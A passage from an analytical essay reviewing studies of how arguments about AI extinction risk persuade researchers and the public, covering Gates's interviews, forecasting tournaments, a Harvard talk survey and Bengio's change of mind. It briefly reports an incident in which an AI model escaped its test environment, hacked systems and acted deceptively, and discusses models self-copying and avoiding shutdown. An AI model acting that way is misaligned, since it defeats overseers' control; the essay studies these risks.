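The authors' reputations may also have affected the ranking, because readers could see who wrote each piece. A commenter suspected that whether a claim sounds deep or "speculative" depends on whether you respect the person making it. Steinhardt was a machine learning professor, while Cotra and Carlsmith worked for a grantmaker. Gates thought that status probably mattered. Status can't explain the whole ranking, though, because Gates, who wasn't an AI researcher, came second, and Russell, the textbook author, came fifth.

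Everyone also read the texts in the same order. Russell and Bowman came first, then Steinhardt, Carlsmith, Cotra, Christiano, Gates and Schulman, which took about three and a half hours in total. Carlsmith's talk therefore came right after the most popular text, and nobody can tell how it would have done with a fresh audience.

Russell's essay shows how much the setting matters. It came fifth of eight here, but readers in Field's experiment liked an excerpt from it best of the four readings. That experiment did measure beliefs, but it had too few readers to show which text persuaded best, so neither study can settle whether to start with extinction or with technical problems.

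A better study would separate factors that the pilot mixed together. One author could write two versions of an essay about reward design, identical except that one ends by explaining how failures in reward design might lead to extinction. Each version could go out under a well-known professor's name or an unknown one (with the professor's permission, and an explanation to the readers afterwards). Each researcher would read one of the four versions, assigned at random, and give a risk estimate a month later. If readers rated the essay with the extinction ending as less likable but gave higher risk estimates, the advice to avoid that ending would be wrong for anyone trying to change beliefs.

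### The case for saying it plainly

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that people worried about AI should say what they believe "loudly and often". Soares is president of MIRI and wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He thinks listeners pick up on shame, so they will treat extinction as an embarrassing belief if you do, and are more likely to take it seriously if you treat it as a serious and widely shared concern.

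He defines courage as naming the problem you actually fear, and he says you can do this politely. One of his good examples is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." His bad examples include someone who fears superintelligence but talks only about terrorists making bioweapons, and someone who thinks the danger is substantial but says it's worth attention even if the chance is very small. He thinks such substitutions waste an opportunity and make people suspicious, because they can tell something is missing.

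Soares's evidence is mostly anecdotal. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also says that he and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals with advance copies of their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most of the public figures they reached through friends of friends also endorsed it.

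These reactions are surprising, but they come from people who chose to read the book and comment on it. We also can't learn much about researchers from them, since most people working in AI declined to comment. And nobody sent a more cautious version of the book to a similar group of readers for comparison.

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought the governor vetoed it because it was slightly too controversial. Soares had wanted the bill to mention extinction explicitly, and thought politicians had taken it for ordinary red tape because it didn't state its purpose. He admits the veto fits both explanations. His friend later found the book's endorsements surprising, but still wasn't sure a bolder bill would have done better in 2023.

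Buck Shlegeris disagreed with Soares about the bill. He thought a stricter version would have been easier to attack, and couldn't see who would have switched to supporting it. He also thought politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that officials had been receptive when he began meeting their staff in 2023, and that blunt speakers deserve some of the credit. Outside observers can't settle this, because AI improved and the campaigning progressed at the same time.

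Shlegeris also warned against treating a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so. The listener may wonder whether you think they're stupid, and feel less free to ask why you believe it. He tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept, such as by saying that "AI is a huge deal" is a simpler idea than that AI might want to take our resources. This advice seems especially useful with researchers, who have often heard the claim before and have reasons for rejecting it. Soares agreed that people should consider what the listener believes, and said he wasn't telling anyone to feign certainty.

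Another commenter worried that talking about a small chance of an enormous disaster reminds people of Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands attention for a tiny probability by making the stakes big enough. Soares replied that almost nobody who has studied the subject thinks the chance is really small. Others objected that they knew informed sceptics who put it at 1% or less. What counts as candid therefore depends on the speaker's own estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should say so, and then explain why 1% is enough to worry about.

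Someone who is candid about the danger still has to decide what to recommend. One participant, arguing from a risk of around 25%, couldn't honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop" without specifying what kind of stop, because some ways of stopping could make things worse. The participant compared this to the leftists in Iran who confidently said that the Shah's regime had to go, and were right in a sense, but had not considered what might replace it.

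Soares objects to replacing the real concern with a milder one, which is different from discussing a technical problem first. A researcher could say, "I work on reward hacking because I think it could end with people permanently losing control of AI. Can I show you an example?" That takes ten seconds, and the rest of the conversation can be as technical as the listener likes. This is probably the best opening with most researchers, since it gives them an example they can check without hiding why the speaker cares, but no experiment has compared it with the alternatives.

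### Experiments on the public

Researchers are hard to recruit, so most recent experiments on framing have used members of the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. The 18 messages covered six themes, of which jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last.

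A forced choice shows which message people prefer, but not whether it changed their beliefs or would lead them to act. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could change the result. One line about an AI therapist lowered the score of the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero, so better-written lines about extinction might also have scored higher. Still, existential risk did badly in nearly every group, and its best result was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

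Messages about extinction look more effective if the aim is to change beliefs. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in all in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, while a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and job losses, which participants rated as more likely than a catastrophe throughout. This is fairly good evidence that talking about extinction doesn't distract the public from present problems, at least in the few minutes after reading a headline.

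Smaller studies suggest that the kind of message matters, but don't establish how much. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, had 100 Americans, including 20 friends and family, each read one of four short texts. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest and an explanation of literal goals and instrumental convergence scored lowest, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Across all four texts, 79% said the reading had made them more concerned, though the question offered three answers for more concern and only one for less, which may have inflated that figure. Johanna, in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, found that a frightening article raised perceived risk more than a hopeful one but was less credible.

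The most useful result for conversations with researchers may come from focus groups. In July and August 2026, the opinion research firm Engagious tested messages about AI on American conservatives and liberals (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The script covered current problems, emerging problems, catastrophe and proposals for regulation, in that order. In the first round, it supported the part about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

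For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, which now openly acknowledged that the risk sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of the change in their reactions.

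Such an incident is both a technical problem and evidence about losing control, so it makes the two openings less different. It is also empirical, which is what the pilot's readers wanted. But a researcher will ask harder questions than a focus group, such as what instructions the model had and how easy it was to get out. A speaker who can't answer them will lose the advantage of having a real example.

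### Persuasion and manipulation

Some people who worry about AI are uneasy about choosing an opening because it works on people. In the debate that followed the pilot, one commenter suggested that researchers who begin by thinking about related topics might become more receptive to existential risk a few months later, or even come up with the arguments on their own. The commenter compared this to the propaganda technique of influencing what people think about rather than what they conclude. Someone else found this frightening, and said that people who choose arguments for how convincing they are could just as easily convince others of something false.

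The first commenter dropped the comparison but defended the approach. Nobody had proposed saying anything untrue, and the commenter would be happy for sceptics to also start with the points that made most sense to a worried listener. Drawing attention to a topic also leaves people freer to decide that you're wrong about it than pushing them towards a conclusion in one go does.

Both have a point. One test for telling acceptable cases from bad ones is whether the speaker would be willing to disclose the aim. A speaker can say "I'm starting with reward hacking because it's the part you can check" without harming the conversation, but saying "I'm talking about bioweapons because you'd think I was crazy if I told you what really worries me" would ruin it.

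The strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend is a harder case. They want campaigners to mobilize people around jobs and children, partly to win audits and safety tests that could also guard against catastrophe. They have published this plan, which counts in its favour. A campaigner who cares about children's safety and says that the same rules would help with larger dangers passes the test easily, but one who privately thinks chatbots for children are a trivial issue does not. The plan could also fail to win those audits and tests, as Trippenbach and colleagues concede, if governments only restrict chatbots by age.

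The other test is whether the method would work equally well for a false conclusion. The odds form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why this matters:

odds after being persuaded = odds before × P(persuaded | claim true) / P(persuaded | claim false)

Suppose a moving story persuades 60% of listeners whether or not its claim is true. Being persuaded by it is then no evidence either way. Now suppose that inviting listeners to run an experiment persuades 60% of them if the claim is true and 20% if it's false. Listeners are then three times as likely to be persuaded if the claim is true, so a persuaded listener who gave the claim a 5% chance beforehand should now give it about 14%.

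Applied strictly, this test would rule out too much, because clear prose, good manners and a confident voice make false claims more persuasive as well as true ones. Using them to get an argument a fair hearing is harmless, and the problem arises only when people accept the conclusion because of them. Soares's suggestion to ask a sceptic what they know that Nobel laureates don't is somewhere in between. Expert opinion is evidence, but a sceptic could reply that Yann LeCun disagrees with those laureates, and a listener who gives in for lack of an answer has deferred to experts without understanding the argument.

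Testing messages makes the problem worse, because it selects the ones people like. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the techniques that made AI models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This may not carry over to people, but someone who tries ten openings and keeps the most popular could easily end up with the one that leaves out the most. One precaution is to ask readers afterwards what they think the evidence shows, and have a well-informed sceptic mark the answers.

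A commenter on the pilot made a more basic complaint, that it seemed to assume the arguments were right and only the framing needed work. The commenter said many of the researchers appeared to know the basic ideas about safety and reject them for reasons nobody had explored. Gates replied that the interviews with about a hundred researchers had covered some of those reasons. A speaker who has heard such objections many times should be able to say which ones changed their argument and which changed how they present it.

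## How much do arguments and discussions change minds?

Gates collected those reasons in February and March 2022, in video calls with 97 AI researchers. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference, and the other five on recommendation. The researchers received an unsolicited email and an offer of payment, and the calls lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Their average age was about 31, 87 were men, and 38 were working on their doctorates.

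In each call Gates also presented some arguments for worrying about advanced AI, so the interviews were an attempt at persuasion as well as a survey. Five or six months later, Gates asked most of the researchers whether the conversation had made any difference. Such follow-ups are rare, and these researchers belong to the group that people worried about AI most want to persuade.

### What 97 researchers said

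Gates first asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do all the jobs people do now, including a scientist's or a chief executive's. Three quarters of the researchers said at some point that this would happen, but only about a third of those expected it within 50 years. Gates asked this before ChatGPT was released, and the answers would probably be different now.

Gates next raised the alignment problem by describing an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Gates then asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

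Of the 95 who answered, 55 called the argument valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 people did both within the hour. For most of the analysis, anyone who ever called it valid was counted as accepting it, which gives 55 in favour and 40 against. Counting anyone who ever called it invalid as rejecting it would give 37 in favour and 58 against. The data can support little more than Gates's summary that opinion was "pretty split".

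Some researchers objected that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of building AI, or would catch the failures in testing before release. Others thought that nobody would choose an objective with such consequences, or that alignment didn't have to be perfect. These objections are mostly predictions about developers, so someone who makes them can agree that a badly specified goal would be dangerous in a very capable system and still expect somebody to notice in time.

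Another common reply was that people can be misaligned too. Ruthless companies and disloyal employees do a lot of harm but haven't ended the world, so perhaps a misaligned AI wouldn't either. This is reassuring only if the AI is about as limited as those companies and people are.

Researchers were also split over instrumental convergence, which Gates described to them as an incentive for intelligent systems to avoid being switched off. The main objections were that designers would choose a training objective that didn't create the incentive, and that people or other AI systems would monitor the systems. Seventeen researchers said they worried more about people misusing AI, and 11 thought humanity faced bigger risks.

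Gates has answers from 55 people on whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested, 35 said no, 3 were already doing it, and the other 4 apparently gave no clear answer. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, have a more specific research question, or get some incentive. Those who said no often felt the problem wasn't theirs to solve, or wanted to see examples of it in current systems.

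Thirteen of 55 people (24%) were interested, but Gates tended not to ask this question of people who had rejected the arguments or thought that AI would never get that far, because it would have frustrated them. If none of the other 42 was interested, the share among all 97 was 13%.

The classification of the answers was also rather haphazard, as Gates admits. An assistant who hadn't conducted the interviews did most of it. Gates gave some help and made some corrections, but didn't systematically check the assistant's decisions. Neither worked blind, so what they knew about a researcher could influence how they read an ambiguous answer.

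### Half a year later

Gates sent the follow-up questions to 86 of the 97 researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action at work. If the four who didn't reply had all answered no to both questions, the shares would be 49% and 14%. The 11 others were probably the researchers whose transcripts had been published separately, a group that included five mostly senior people Gates had chosen because their opinions about safety seemed particularly worth hearing.

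The 51% figure is encouraging but vague. The question didn't ask how people's beliefs had changed, so a researcher who now found the arguments weaker than expected could truthfully have said yes. Nobody recorded risk estimates before and after. Some participants may also have said yes out of politeness, since the person asking was the friendly interviewer who had paid them. A "new action" could have been anything from starting a project to mentioning the subject to a colleague.

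Oddly, none of the 12 people who took a new action had said during the interview that they were interested in alignment research. This may be chance, since we would expect only about two of the 12 to have said so if interest made no difference.

Gates then spent more than 40 hours looking for ways to predict which researchers would become interested, and mostly failed. Knowing a researcher's age, or whether they worked in a university or a company, helped little. Researchers who accepted the arguments, or expected AGI sooner, were no more likely than others to report a lasting effect. People who had heard of AI safety before were slightly more likely to accept the arguments. Newcomers may have been more likely to report a lasting effect, but Gates found this pattern unclear.

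Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the arguments (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). Gates compared many pairs of variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, and about one in twenty such tests looks significant by chance. This result would still be significant after correcting for about 25 tests, so it's more credible than most of the others. But we can't tell from it whether better researchers are better judges of the risk or are just around more people who talk about it.

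Interest in alignment research hardly depended on whether people accepted the arguments. Gates suspects that researchers thought they were being asked a more practical question: whether they were free to take on a project close to their own work, on whatever they understood alignment to be. If so, answering every objection may still not recruit anyone, and Hobbhahn's suggestions about reward design might do more good.

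Gates asked researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview. Of the 58 researchers with a recorded answer, 24 said yes, though Gates rarely asked people who seemed unlikely to say yes. Those who said yes were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later, and none of those who said no reported a new action. Gates recommends asking this question in any such conversation. It takes ten seconds, but an agreeable person might say yes both then and months later.

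The results may also depend on the interviewer. Gates, in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), compares the interviews to therapy, because the relationship between the two people affects how open they are, independently of the arguments. Gates was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, had done some work on AI, and comes across as friendly. Gates also thinks that established researchers have more developed worldviews than students, so changing their minds takes more of a dialogue.

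### Four months, then eight weeks

Few of the researchers Gates interviewed had thought much about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, tested people who were willing to think about it for months. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (generalists with excellent records in forecasting contests) estimated various risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

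Critics of the tournament suspected that the participants hadn't engaged enough. Scott Alexander suggested that many had never really encountered the arguments about AI, and that this might include some of the AI experts if they worked on things like robot arms. Others complained that nobody present could properly make the case for concern.

FRI responded with a smaller and more intense project in April and May 2023, the adversarial collaboration that found such weak cruxes. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in full in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. They recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. For the other side, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and chose 11 AI safety researchers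 and generalists who knew a lot about AI. They expected these people to put the risk above 10%.

For eight weeks the two groups argued on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls, about 35 of which had a moderator. Each pair had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. The sceptics also did background reading and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

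Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 barely changed:

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose while their mean fell, so they didn't move in any consistent direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but only one of the six clearly did so because of what they had learned about an argument. That participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Three others said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. (GPT-4 had come out just before the project began.) Another had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and the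 last gave no reason.

The fifth person's reason also shows how narrow the definition of catastrophe was. It covered only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. It excluded a permanent AI takeover that left eight billion people alive, which many people would call an existential catastrophe.

At the end of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' case closely resembled what the opponents had written. They think this is moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other. But they didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, and a few complained that it hadn't.

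Although the sceptics did not move, people do change their minds in other settings. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites earlier experiments in which personalised, evidence-based conversations with an AI system durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But conspiracy theories are usually about past events, for which there are records, and no such records exist for predictions about 2100.

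Other adversarial collaborations are a fairer comparison. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 of them, on subjects such as memory and political prejudice. About a third said they had updated their beliefs, about a quarter said they hadn't, and the rest gave more complicated answers. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". The scholars had usually run an experiment together, and everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished the project, so even these figures probably overstate how often discussion changes minds.

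### What the best crux was worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising and about an hour each on four. For each one they estimated how likely it was to come true, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues worked out how likely a catastrophe would be if it did not.

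They scored a crux by how much a person could expect to learn from the answer. Call the crux *c* and the catastrophe X, as with Anna and Ben. The distance between an old estimate *p* and a new one *q* is

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and the value of the crux is the average distance the person would move:

value = P(c) × D(P(X | c), P(X)) + P(not c) × D(P(X | not c), P(X))

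The logarithms give small probabilities more weight than subtraction would. In the example Rosenberg and colleagues use, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The question's value is only 2.08% of what Alice would gain from an oracle who told her whether the catastrophe will happen, but it was a good crux by this project's standards. Participants' own best questions did somewhat better, with medians of 5.3% among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics.

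A second measure scored a crux by how much it would narrow the gap between two people. The best one was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Versions of this question came first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. For a typical pair, a sceptic and a concerned participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael, the numbers were:

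| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Evaluators don't find them | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance of such a finding and Yael 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combined into 22%. Weighting the gaps with and without the finding by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. The published figure is slightly different, at 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%, because the percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement. Either way, the gap would shrink by about one point out of 23.

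Blake's view hardly changes whatever happens. If several more years passed without these abilities appearing, the gap would narrow because Yael would become a little less worried. If the abilities did appear, the two would disagree more than before, like Anna and Ben.

Small changes in sceptics' estimates don't show that they are simply stubborn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1% or higher by 2030, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Anyone very confident, including someone confident of doom, has to expect small changes. The median sceptic said a positive finding from METR would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%. But they gave such a finding only a 1% chance, which looks low after the Hugging Face incident.

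Several popular topics were worth nothing to the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would speed up and whether the government would require testing of AI systems. Apart from the METR question, the two groups mostly wanted to know about different things. The concerned group cared about progress on alignment, while the sceptics, who doubted that anything could kill everyone, cared about lethal technologies and AI actually seeking power.

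Each group's most informative question was whether people on its own side would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Rohin Shah, would halve their risk estimates by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't change their estimates at all. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become much more worried.

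This could be deference or a reasonable way to use other people's research. If Christiano and Shah both became much less worried, they would probably have a reason, and their admirers could expect it to be a good one before knowing what it was. Either way, it suggests that a sceptic who wants to persuade the concerned group should start with the people it trusts.

The groups agreed more than their headline estimates suggest. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including halving the population or making life miserable, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of the argument was therefore about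 speed. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

Personality may also have played a part. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines and answering emails, and some early readers of the results guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

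These findings all come from 22 people, whom the organisers chose partly because they disagreed strongly. Only two of the sceptics were experts in a relevant field, so the findings are better evidence about superforecasters than about machine learning researchers in a typical university department.

### An evening at Harvard

On the evening of 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

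About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed a survey both before and after. People chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or something similarly bad, such as 40–60%. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 did not change. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

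The change depended on how much people said they had already heard or read about the arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all.)

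The groups are small. The 60% is nine people, who moved up by about one range each. Most ranges in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide, so a move from 58% to 62% would have registered as a 20-point change. The 20% of experts who moved down are two people, and Kestin and Soares rightly call that evidence weak.

"Expert" is also misleading here. These ten people rated themselves as experts on the arguments for existential risk, which doesn't make them AI researchers, and only eight of the 89 were non-student academics. They gave the rating after the event, so the discussion may have influenced how much they thought they had known beforehand.

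This audience arrived with a median estimate of 50%, compared with 5% in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. People who choose to attend an event about existential risk are presumably more worried than most. The question was also conditional on AI companies proceeding "largely unimpeded", so someone who expected governments to step in might have given a lower figure without that condition.

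Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If none of them changed their minds, the mean rise was about 4 points instead of 6. Everyone who answered the second survey had just spent an hour with a speaker who obviously hoped to convince them. The survey was anonymous, which reduces but doesn't remove the pressure to please him.

The study had no control group, such as people who heard a talk against the risk or about something else. Kestin and Soares report that their data are 3,734 times more likely under the hypothesis that best fits them than if people were equally likely to move up or down. This is good evidence that the rise wasn't random, but it doesn't show whether a sound argument or a charismatic speaker caused it. Soares also wrote the paper with Kestin, who moderated the event. They disclose this and most of the study's other limitations, but a study by an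 independent team would have been more convincing.

### What the three studies measured

| | Gates's interviews | Adversarial collaboration | Harvard event |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 AI researchers, 82 in the follow-up | 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants | 89 members of a public audience |
| Time spent | 40 to 60 minutes | Median of 80 hours for sceptics, 31 for the concerned | About an hour |
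| Measure | Whether they said their beliefs or work had changed | Risk estimates | Risk estimates in seven ranges |
| Final measurement | After five to six months | After eight weeks | The same evening |
| Control group | None | None | None |

Gates's 51%, the five-point fall among the concerned forecasters and the six-point rise at Harvard can't be ranked because they measure different things. A sceptic whose estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% could truthfully have told Gates that the project had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Someone at Harvard whose estimate rose by 20 points may have moved back down within days. Among these attempts to persuade experts, only Field's small reading trial had a control group, and it found no significant effect.

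Still, people who are new to the subject seem easier to persuade than people who have already taken a position. The Harvard results are the clearest evidence of this, and Gates's impressions and the stalemate among the forecasters are consistent with it. This is to be expected, since people who have taken a position have probably already heard many of the arguments.

### Why newcomers can move towards a mistake

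People who know little about a subject also know few of the objections, which may explain the Harvard newcomers' response better than open-mindedness or the quality of the argument. Suppose someone starts at 50% and hears three arguments for concern at a talk, each of which doubles the odds they assign. They leave at 89%. Over the next year they hear three equally good replies, each of which halves the odds, and they return to 50%. A survey on the night of the talk would record the rise but miss the later fall.

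Kestin raised some counterarguments, but an author who has spent years on a subject can usually answer objections better than a moderator can press them. An equally skilled sceptic might have moved the same nine people to a lower range.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll that shows how easily the direction of people's responses can change. AI Impacts asked about 570 Americans for a risk estimate, showed each of them one argument, and asked again. In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. In the main round, without the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it more compelling than most of the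 real arguments, although it raised their estimates less than most did. So at least some of the movement in such polls has little to do with how good the argument is.

In the Harvard data, Kestin and Soares found that people who had already heard a lot of the arguments did not arrive significantly more worried than those who had heard a little. They should have, if hearing the arguments raised people's estimates permanently. The effect may wear off, or people may later come across objections that cancel it. It may also be that newcomers who choose to attend such an event are unusually worried to begin with, which would make the comparison less informative. Surveying the same people again after six months, as Gates did, would help to separate these explanations.

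The fact that the experts didn't change their minds isn't evidence against the arguments, either. People who know the arguments well have already taken them into account if they are sound, or found the flaws if they are not, so they would give the same answer after the talk in both cases.

Predictions that events can confirm or refute will provide better evidence about who is right. In the 2022 tournament, the experts predicted that AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters predicted 2035. AI reached that standard in 2025, so both groups' dates were too late, but the experts were closer. Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration will have answers by 2030, and FRI plans to see which side did better. It says it doesn't know how much the results should affect anyone's estimate for 2100, since someone can correctly predict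 how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether it kills anyone.

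## Why do some people respond with denial or fatalism?

Yoshua Bengio changed his mind about existential risk over a few months in 2023, and it seems to have been mainly because of a chatbot. Years earlier, David Krueger had argued with him about the risk but had convinced him only that it was possible. Bengio described his 2023 change of mind in August of that year in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. His account is useful because he has held both positions and thought about why each seemed reasonable to him at the time.

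### Bengio's change of mind

Before 2023, Bengio thought human-level AI was plausible but decades to centuries away. The systems in his lab were so incompetent compared with people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected AI to bring large benefits well before it became dangerous, and he doubted anyone could design safety mechanisms for systems nobody yet knew how to build. He was glad some people studied safety, and he kept trying to make neural networks reason deliberately.

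He had already read Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before publication and understood its arguments intellectually, but he still believed that AI research was good on balance. He writes that he was "somehow looking the other way".

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more struck by how well it worked. He had argued in his papers that such systems lacked some of the ingredients for reasoning. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

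Geoffrey Hinton made the new estimate more alarming by pointing out that people exchange about 39 bits per second when they talk, while computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster. AI that used the same principles as human intelligence would therefore be well above the human level. After reading more about AI safety, Bengio concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

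Bengio changed his mind mostly about timing. He had thought existential risk deserved some attention but was relevant only in the distant future, and he gave up that view when that future began to look closer.

His later accounts put more weight on his family. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he hadn't taken the arguments seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, and that "love, not fear" made him change direction. The two explanations fit together, because his grandchild was 20 months old when he wrote the essay, and on his new estimate human-level AI would probably arrive before the child turned 22. Still, these are one person's memories, and people are often wrong about what changed their minds.

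He found the change painful. He told TIME in 2023 that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been "actually building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". He had built his career and identity on the idea that his work was good for society, and accepting the argument meant questioning that idea. He thinks people in this position tend to brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments, and some days he wished he could do the same.

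Bengio also wondered how intelligent colleagues with similar values could disagree so strongly. He attributes this partly to the lack of statistics or a reliable model for what happens when machines become smarter than people. He compares the researchers to machine learning models that fit the same data but make very different predictions where data are scarce. He thinks that in such conditions confirmation bias and self-serving bias can easily influence people's conclusions, including his own. He criticises both those who are certain of doom and those who ridicule the risk as science fiction.

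Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier, but that by January 2026 his optimism had risen "by a big margin". He credited his research at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in 2025, on what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would make honest predictions about the world without having goals of its own. He also said that many leaders of AI companies share his concerns but believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good. He called this "motivated cognition" and said he had experienced it in his own research.

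In September, RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reported Bengio's warning that humanity was losing control of AI. This is consistent with his belief that a safe design is possible, because he thinks the companies are building something else. But his hope rests on his own research programme, Scientist AI, and he admits that few people who focus on catastrophic risks share his hope. Some critics think Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, according to 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*. Bengio has as much reason to check his optimism for motivated reasoning as a company's researchers do.

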